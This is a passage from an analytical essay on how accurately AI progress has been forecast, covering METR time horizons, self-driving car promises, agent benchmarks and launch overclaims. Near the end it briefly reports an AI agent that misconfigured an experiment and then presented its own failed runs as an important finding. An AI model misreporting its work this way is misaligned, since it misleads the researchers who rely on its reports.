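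In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given that less than a 4% chance. In February, they had judged AI's contribution to software research to be behind schedule.

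The November result concerns only one part of the scenario, and METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3 and 3. Still, it shows the danger of projecting a pace forward. In February the forecasters projected the pace they had measured, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, and calculated that the scenario's final surge in ability would start in mid-2028 and end in mid-2030. Nine months later they all expected AI to be able to replace a company's best human researchers in 2027.

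Even a pace of 65% would not necessarily have been a downward surprise to the scenario's writers. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described their modal forecast, the single most likely date, and that their median was later. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail of late dates, because something can always take much longer than expected but can't arrive before today. The writers therefore believed from the start that progress was more likely to fall behind the scenario than to get ahead of it.

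Cotra's verdict on one of her own forecasts changed even faster. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported that year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she went higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she soon called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. But this new verdict was also a forecast, since ten months of the year remained and the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

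### Which predictions get counted

People remember spectacular predictions, especially those that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The misses include Musk's prediction, Amodei's, and one about AI agents by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The ledger credits it to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Paul Christiano. If the ledger had listed Christiano's side of the bet, it would have gained an upward surprise.

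The ledger's score also depends on its rules. It counts Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiology as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, a figure that measures jobs, not capability.

A broader list gives a better record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. For the 2025 predictions alone, half credit raises the rate from 20% to 45%. The report advises readers to be suspicious of the partials.

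A hit rate doesn't show whether the misses were too optimistic or too pessimistic, however. The report's worst recent miss, a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would fade, was too pessimistic. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. That counted as a miss in 2024, though it later came true. Most of the report's misses were likewise wrong only about timing.

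Biases in opposite directions can cancel out when different kinds of questions are pooled. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to forecast AI progress on 111 questions, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. When Open Philanthropy (2023) pooled these, the results were spread across the percentiles as expected for an unbiased forecaster. But the forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high on economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

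The pooled result therefore combined errors that cancelled out. Some of the overestimates had little to do with capability. One set of questions was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers may depend on conference deadlines. On the questions closest to capability, forecasters underestimated progress. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so this pattern isn't simply a product of the boom that followed.

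Organisers also prefer questions on which people disagree, because they learn little from questions with obvious answers. Forecasters miss more often on contested questions than they would on everyday expectations. Surveys also leave out anything nobody thought to ask about, such as whether a model that wins Olympiad gold can read a clock. Epoch AI notes that the AI Digest survey's topics reflect the outlook of *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research. Such a survey would not include a dangerous ability that a developer had never considered, so formal forecasts probably undercount the surprises most relevant to whether developers unknowingly deploy dangerous models.

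Anyone grading a vague claim has to decide what it meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define powerful AI itself before it could say how likely Anthropic's prediction was. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that people who debate abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff" often talk past each other, and that concrete stories would reveal where they disagree.

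Forecasters can also redefine success afterwards. In October 2025 Amodei said his prediction about code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams, you know, not uniformly". Redwood Research believed those teams were a minority. It was less worried that Amodei had made an aggressive prediction than that he hadn't clearly admitted it was wrong. Sceptics can make the definition of success stricter, as Rodney Brooks may have done when he decided that driverless taxis with remote help were not what people had promised.

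Hindsight bias, the tendency to remember an outcome as more predictable than it was, makes surprises in both directions look smaller. Cotra's record shows why written forecasts matter. She felt that in earlier years she had made the errors people are commonly thought to make, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's usefulness in the real world, but she had not written down clear predictions. When she wrote them down for 2025, she overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

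### What a fair tally would need

A fair tally would use a list of questions fixed before anyone knew the answers. It would include tasks that look easy as well as famous milestones, and it would keep capability separate from sales and share prices. Forecasters would give full probability distributions, and someone else would grade the forecasts on dates announced in advance. A prediction that came true late would still count as a miss, with a note of how late it was.

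The tally would not count related questions, such as benchmarks whose scores rise together, as separate surprises. It would report each result's percentile and its gap from the forecast. It would also include near-hits, since dropping them can make a mostly accurate record seem to err in only one direction.

It would also compare every forecaster with a simple rule. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, and the Cybench forecast missed partly because it did not extend a trend. If people miss a result that the rule gets right, they misjudged the evidence, but if the rule misses it too, the pace of progress has changed.

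The expert panel and the AI Digest survey come closest to this standard, but their participants mostly forecast the whole field. A tally would bear directly on unknowing deployment if developers predicted, before testing, what their own unreleased models could do, and the predictions were then published beside the results.

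## Whether self-driving cars are the rule or the exception

Self-driving cars are the sceptics' best example of a downward surprise. Companies that could see their own test results promised driverless cars by a certain year, and nearly all of them missed their deadlines.

### The promises

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the person can look away but must take over when the car alerts them to. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over, but only within a set area and in suitable conditions. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a human could.

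The best-known promises date from 2012 to 2019:

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | On the road at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people could ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Trial riders near Phoenix, usually with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Driver assistance that a person had to supervise |
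| Ford, 2016 | Level 4 taxis with no steering wheel, in large numbers | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such trip |
| General Motors, 2017 | A robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | No Tesla robotaxis |

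Google's project, which became Waymo in 2016, came closest. In October 2020, three years after Brin's date, it opened a driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix. Regulation explains little of that delay. Arizona allowed driverless cars from 2018, but Waymo kept employees at the wheel when it launched its paid service there that December.

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions by car and technology executives, which he first compiled in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true by then. He noted in January 2026 that no company claimed to have reached level 5.

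Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. To test respondents' forecasting, they asked how likely level 4 vehicles were to be available by the end of 2019 and level 5 vehicles by the end of 2021. They wanted milestones that could plausibly arrive within three years, so they evidently thought a car that could drive anywhere by 2021 was worth asking about. The paper doesn't report the answers, so we can't tell from it whether AI researchers were as optimistic as carmakers. However, 41 of 157 experts gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one of the survey's four near-term milestones, which suggests that many were overconfident.

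### Why good driving came long before safe driving

Self-driving cars could handle most ordinary trips years before anyone could safely remove the driver. Safety depends on rare events, and an ordinary trip contains few of them.

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every R miles on average, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it makes none in m miles is about

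P(no mistake) = e^(−m/R)

A car with an R of 1,000 completes a 20-mile demonstration without a mistake 98% of the time, and a car with an R of 1,000,000 does so 99.998% of the time. The second car is a thousand times safer but only 1.02 times as likely to give a perfect demonstration. At 10,000 miles a year, the first car would make ten dangerous mistakes a year and the second would make one a century.

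Proving that a car is safe takes much longer than showing that it can drive. To be 95% confident that a car makes fewer than one mistake every R miles, testers need about 3R miles without a mistake, because a car that averaged one every R miles would have about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving that far without one. The lower standard therefore requires 3,000 miles and the higher one 3 million. A single car driving 200 miles a day would cover the first distance in about two weeks and the second in 41 years.

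Engineers who doubled R every year would need ten years to achieve this improvement, even though it raises the share of miles without a mistake only from 99.9% to 99.9999%.

Progress can also slow as the remaining mistakes become rarer. Imagine that one common problem causes half of a car's mistakes, one every 2,000 miles, and that 5,000 other problems cause the rest, each causing one every 10 million miles. Fixing the common problem doubles R from 1,000 to 2,000. To get R to a million, engineers must fix all but ten of the others, most of which they would not encounter in 3 million miles of testing. Real progress need not be this slow, because better driving software may fix many problems at once, but quick early gains are a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

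During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, stationary Waymos blocked many intersections, according to Brooks. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Because every car ran similar software, one rare event affected many of them together, contrary to the assumption that mistakes are independent. Waymo has also recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

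### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo began 2026 in five American cities and had promised to add five more that year. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 by early September. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas at almost the same time. On either count, Waymo expanded faster than it had promised. When it enters a new city, it often limits rides at first to people who have signed up, but it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

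Waymo's ridership has grown enormously, though not quite as fast as the early trend implied. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a rise from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and calculates that the same growth rate would bring a million a week by early 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the April peak. Nobody outside the company has an exact national figure, but Herger's tentative estimate of 4 million trips a month works out to about 930,000 a week.

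Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. That count is small, but even the top of its 95% confidence range, about nine, would be far below 58.

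The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and selected those that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer such crashes per mile than for human drivers, and the institute's president called the cars safer "on a limited scale". Carrier Management (2026) gives the sample as 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively few miles.

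These comparisons have some limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people inside to be hurt. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, which could distort its injury figures considerably. Pedestrian injuries are a better test, because an empty car can still hit someone, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. TechSpot notes that the average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

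Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's record up to March came entirely from city roads that the company had mapped in advance. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the roads where they operate, but it can't yet show how a level 5 car would do.

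Tesla's service is much smaller and started later. It launched in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. That October, Musk announced that the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. He also wanted the service to reach six more cities by then, including Phoenix and Las Vegas, but it reached none of them in time.

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's cars there seemed to be running without monitors by August. The Cybercab started carrying passengers in Austin in September. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, lists eight cities in Texas and Florida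 with a Tesla service by November 19. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have supervising drivers because of California's rules. Musk was too optimistic about 2025, but Brooks seems to have underestimated what Tesla would do the following year.

Tesla announced on September 3 that its cars had driven over a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so even if Tesla's cars had none over that distance, it would show almost nothing about how often they have such crashes. Tesla has also promised privately owned self-driving cars for years but has not yet delivered them. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that customers may receive Cybercabs by the end of the year but would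 not be able to use them.

### Whether remote help disqualifies a car

In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his date. He didn't count his prediction as wrong, mainly because remote staff help the cars. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

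If remote help is acceptable, one of his driving predictions was wrong by at least eight years, but two others still stand. He expected a more limited driverless taxi, with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021, and the San Francisco services he considered as candidates date from 2023. He expected driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028, and Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities during 2027 to prove him wrong.

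Counting San Francisco's service also changes whose date was closer. If that service arrived in 2024, General Motors was five years too early about robotaxis in big cities, and Brooks was too late by more than that. But General Motors was wrong about its own product. Its subsidiary Cruise carried passengers without drivers for a while, until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

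Brooks argues that in 2017 "self-driving car" meant a car that needed no human input after someone told it where to go. Remote staff also cost money, and much of the reason to build robotaxis was to avoid paying drivers. The opposing argument is that the staff only answer a question or indicate where a car should go when its software can't work that out, while the car does the steering and braking. IIHS researchers classify Waymo's cars as level 4, while Brooks rates them somewhat lower.

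How often the cars need help is more informative than whether they need it at all. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which is about one every 200 miles. There were about 4 stops for every 100 rides, so at least 96% of rides had none. The true rate may be higher, because a count of stops could leave out advice given to a moving car. The count also leaves out help from the people Waymo pays about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open.

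The stops average 73 an hour across the state. If each took two minutes, fewer than three employees could handle the average load, so help could be cheap on a normal day. A power cut that leaves hundreds of cars needing help at the same time is a harder problem. For the purpose of judging capability, Waymo's cars drive themselves within their service areas and request help at a known rate. They fall well short of what executives promised in 2017 but are well ahead of what Brooks expected for 2026.

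### How far the lesson carries

Sceptics expect AI in general to follow the pattern of self-driving cars, in which a striking demonstration attracts money, early progress is quick, and engineers then spend a decade on rare failures. Brooks expects the same from humanoid robots. One manufacturer's chief executive has said that they will be in 10% of American homes by 2030, while Brooks reports that current models can't get up after a fall and are unsafe to stand near when they walk. The executive's forecast closely resembles the old promises about self-driving cars, because a household robot would also have to avoid rare accidents around people.

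People who reject the template point out that driving is physical, dangerous and heavily regulated, whereas much software work allows another try. Retries can make an unreliable system very useful. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a dependable check identifies the correct answers. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%

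A self-driving car can't undo a collision and try again, whereas a mathematician using AI can discard failed proofs until one passes a proof checker. This is part of why AI could settle open problems while still making mistakes. Retrying helps less if the model repeats the same misunderstanding on each attempt, or if the check misses errors.

The useful distinction is therefore whether someone can catch a mistake before it does harm, which is not always the same as whether the work is physical or digital. Self-driving cars are a close comparison for forecasts that AI will diagnose patients without a doctor, or move money and change live computer systems without anyone checking, but a weak one for forecasts about proofs, draft documents and code with thorough tests. AI agents can fall into either group, depending on how much supervision they get.

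Some dangerous abilities are also useful even when they fail often. An attacker whose program fails 999 times and breaks into a bank on the next attempt has still succeeded. Even if AI takes a long time to become dependable, it could become dangerous sooner in the hands of someone who can tolerate failures.

The best evidence would be how long a system takes to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding 99.9% of the time on the same unsupervised task. Driving will look like the rule for unsupervised work if this takes a decade in bookkeeping or medical diagnosis, and like the exception if it takes a year or two. Records of how often people have to step in would also help, if companies collect them in ordinary use rather than in demonstrations. Waymo's rate of remote assistance per mile was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, so even for driving it isn't clear how quickly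 the remaining need for help will shrink.

Self-driving cars are weaker evidence about how developers judge systems they have already built, because most of the broken promises concerned cars that didn't exist yet. When Waymo kept employees at the wheel in 2018, it was treating its existing car as less capable than the one Google had promised. Cruise is more worrying because it removed the drivers and then had to withdraw its cars after a pedestrian was hurt. A company can endanger people by overestimating what its system can handle, even when the system has no hidden abilities.

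## Whether the AI agents of 2024 and 2025 failed or were early

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The forecast has a date but no probability, because "may" could mean anything from an outside chance to near-certainty.

Other executives were more definite. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that OpenAI's chief product officer said 2025 was the year ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The head of the software company Salesforce promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. In January 2026, Newport concluded that none of this had happened. Palazzolo and Muppidi called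 Altman overly optimistic in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*.

### What early testers found

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, one of the first agents sold as a software engineer, with a much-criticised video. The research company Answer.AI spent about a month testing it on 20 tasks, and in January 2025 reported three successes, 14 failures and three unclear results.

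Agents did little better at office work. Researchers led by a group at Carnegie Mellon University built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and administration. The best agent finished 24% of them in December 2024, and a newer model reached about 30% in 2025. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* describes a more recent test, with tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take professionals several hours. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has the top score, 75.5%. Because the two tests use different tasks, the gap between their scores is only a rough sign of progress.

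OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, and ChatGPT agent, released in July, could use websites on a person's behalf. Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. AI Futures Project found that such agents struggled to attract users, as its scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. *AI 2027* described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and still predicted that AI would take over AI research two years later. Some of the people who expected the fastest progress had therefore predicted that agents would perform poorly in 2025, so that poor performance is weak evidence against fast progress.

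The hardest of the early tests, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), used 240 real freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated videos and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. ChatGPT agent succeeded on about three.

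By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had set a record of 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The record had risen more than sixfold in less than a year, though Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. Some of the gain came from better elicitation, as the testers now gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work.

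### Why small errors ruined long tasks

Agents have to get many steps right in a row. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is

P = pⁿ

At 95% per step, the agent finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. The differences are larger on longer tasks:

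| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right almost never finishes a long job. People who watch it work for a minute will expect too much of it, while those who see only the final result may not notice how close it came.

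The same arithmetic makes later progress look sudden. If developers start with an error rate of 5% per step and keep halving it, success on a 100-step task goes from 0.6% to 8%, then 28%, 53% and 73%. Each halving is the same proportional improvement, but customers see a useless product become a useful one after two or three of them. Halving a small error rate also roughly doubles the length of task that the agent finishes half the time, so steady cuts in errors would produce the repeated doublings that METR has measured.

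Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. With a constant error rate, the time horizon at 80% reliability would be about a third of the horizon at 50%. For the best software agents of late 2025 it was about a fifth, which suggests that some fairly short tasks contain an obstacle the agent can't get past. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents could not do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Compounding errors therefore explain failures in long software tasks better than they explain failures in freelance work.

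Agents also had difficulty operating computers by sight. On the original Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it worked by sight. The difference is about two projects and could be chance, but it agrees with METR's finding that time horizons were far shorter for visual computer use. Agents have since improved at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

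Agents also did not detect their own mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted or empty files in 17.6% of the work agents handed in. A common fault was a video far shorter than the client had ordered, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A person would have caught most of these mistakes by opening the file.

Catching mistakes can be as valuable as avoiding them. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps but finds and repairs a fraction c of those errors, the rate that matters is

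e × (1 − c)

An agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors has an effective error rate of 1%, so it finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time, compared with 36% if it repaired none. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that adding a second agent as a critic improved the results.

But AI critics have similar weaknesses. When the center had an AI system grade the projects, the system accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader had to open the 3D model in the right software to discover this, which AI graders still did poorly.

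### Coding agents and the time-horizon measurements

Software work avoids many of these problems. An agent can do most of it by typing commands, and it can run tests that reveal mistakes. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and programmers evidently found work it could do. By early September it was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to a company statement quoted by the AI Futures Project.

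Newport acknowledges that coding agents were good, but he describes them as an achievement of "previous years" that the industry then failed to extend to other work. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent both came out in 2025, the year Altman was forecasting, so dating coding agents earlier leaves out the best evidence for his forecast.

METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take skilled people, show how quickly agents improved at software. The longest horizons for public models rose as follows:

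| When | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

Growth also sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Even so, models fell short of the 8 hours that he had seen good reasons to think they might reach by that August.

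After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. They also found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested.

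Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon now looks better than her later guess of more than 100 hours. Her original range was about 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 (80th), according to Planned Obsolescence, and METR's highest figure for a public model in November was 27. Unreleased models may do better, and the tasks have changed, but she seems to have overcorrected after one noisy measurement.

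### How much the hours mean

The February figure was noisy because METR had run short of hard tasks. Most tasks behind the original measurements took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To measure a model, researchers need tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest they had. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The harder tasks in the November update partly fix this, but they make earlier and later figures less comparable. Extending the February estimate at the November growth rate would give about 70 hours, not 27.

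The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task, and estimates a time when nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

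The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons move together and their growth rate stays the same. But the growth rate could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

A 27-hour horizon also describes tasks with checkable answers, which the model still fails half the time, so it does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Models fell short on METR's own open-ended tasks, such as designing a useful AI evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, the co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, said that this did not surprise him, according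 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam gives the strongest sceptical reading, comparing benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. He puts the best 80% horizon on benchmarks in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate. That internal estimate would therefore be about 12 minutes.

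However, Naam extrapolated his 26.7 hours from a different index, and METR did not measure it. Two months later METR did find a horizon of about that length, but at 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as it was in late 2025, it would be about 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times the internal figure. Vague or impossible requests from staff could explain some of the remaining gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

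### The verdict of failure, a year later

At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that agents had not turned out to be reliable, which was correct for general work. He also told Newport that the language models behind these agents would never be able to deliver what companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy agreed that the industry had been overpredicting, but he expected a "Decade of the Agent" rather than a dead end. The 2026 results fit Karpathy's view better than Marcus's. The best agents are built on language models, and although they still fail most freelance projects, they complete several times as many as before.

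Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, but their work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. The standards they met may also have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't show that agents are 65% of the way to doing the job.

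One failure closely resembles those of 2025. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a researcher who trusted the report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two that top Epoch's general index of capability, and none met the employee standard. Newport's claim that nobody knew how to build general digital employees therefore still holds for this kind of work. But he also wrote that he was done with predictions and wanted people to react to AI's present abilities. Anyone who used the agents of January 2026 as a guide to the rest of the year would have been surprised by how much agents improved.

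### When late becomes wrong

Altman's forecast was an overestimate if it was about companies in general, because a late arrival is a downward surprise however short the delay. It was nearly right if he meant only that the first useful agents would appear somewhere, because coding agents were doing paid work in 2025. His wording allows both readings, but the promises about paperwork and hotel bookings show that OpenAI had more than programming in mind.

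Dividing the actual wait by the predicted one makes the size of the error easier to judge. Altman predicted a wait of about a year. If dependable agents for general office work arrive at the end of 2027, the ratio will be three. In 2019, Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis within two years. Seven years later, Tesla has nowhere near that number, so his ratio is already above three and still rising.

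This ratio does not capture how much a delay matters in a fast-moving field. When task horizons grow tenfold a year, agents that are a year behind forecast can handle tasks only a tenth as long as expected. A company that had dismissed staff because it expected those agents on time would be in serious trouble. For a government deciding whether to prepare for such agents, expecting them one year too early is a much smaller mistake than expecting them ten years too late. Whether the 2025 forecasts were badly wrong or slightly early therefore depends partly on what people planned to use them for.

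The most useful evidence on whether general agents were only late would be the share of complete non-coding projects that clients accept without revision, measured on a fixed set of tasks, graded by people, and run with the same budget each time. More coding results can't settle the question. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this measure, but it excludes projects that need teamwork or conversation with the client, both of which are a large part of many jobs. It also excludes back-end programming, which is some of the work agents do best.

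Tasks should stay in the set after AI masters them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task keeps the test difficult but also takes a success out of the score, so anyone who looks only at the average will underestimate how much work agents have taken over.

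The index's past scores give a rough test of the view that agents were early. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the odds of success on a project rose about sevenfold, from 0.026 to 0.19. Another such rise over the same length of time would put the best score near 58% by about spring 2027. A score in that range, without another large increase in the help and computing time testers provide, would mean general agents were following a year or two behind coding agents. If the score is still around 20%, the forecasts of 2025 will look much more like the promises about self-driving cars.

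## Whether exaggerated launches and demonstrations count as overestimates

Most of the 2025 promises about agents were forecasts of products that did not exist yet, whereas at a launch a company describes a system it has already built and can test. The company may know exactly how good its system is and still exaggerate, so an overly generous description is not necessarily an overestimate. Sceptics nevertheless count such descriptions as further cases of people overestimating AI.

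### Overclaims and overestimates

An overclaim is a public statement that a system can do more than the speaker believes it can. An overestimate is a sincere belief that is too high. On a single scale, let S be the ability a company states in public, B the ability its staff believe the system has, and A the ability it really has. Then

S − A = (S − B) + (B − A)

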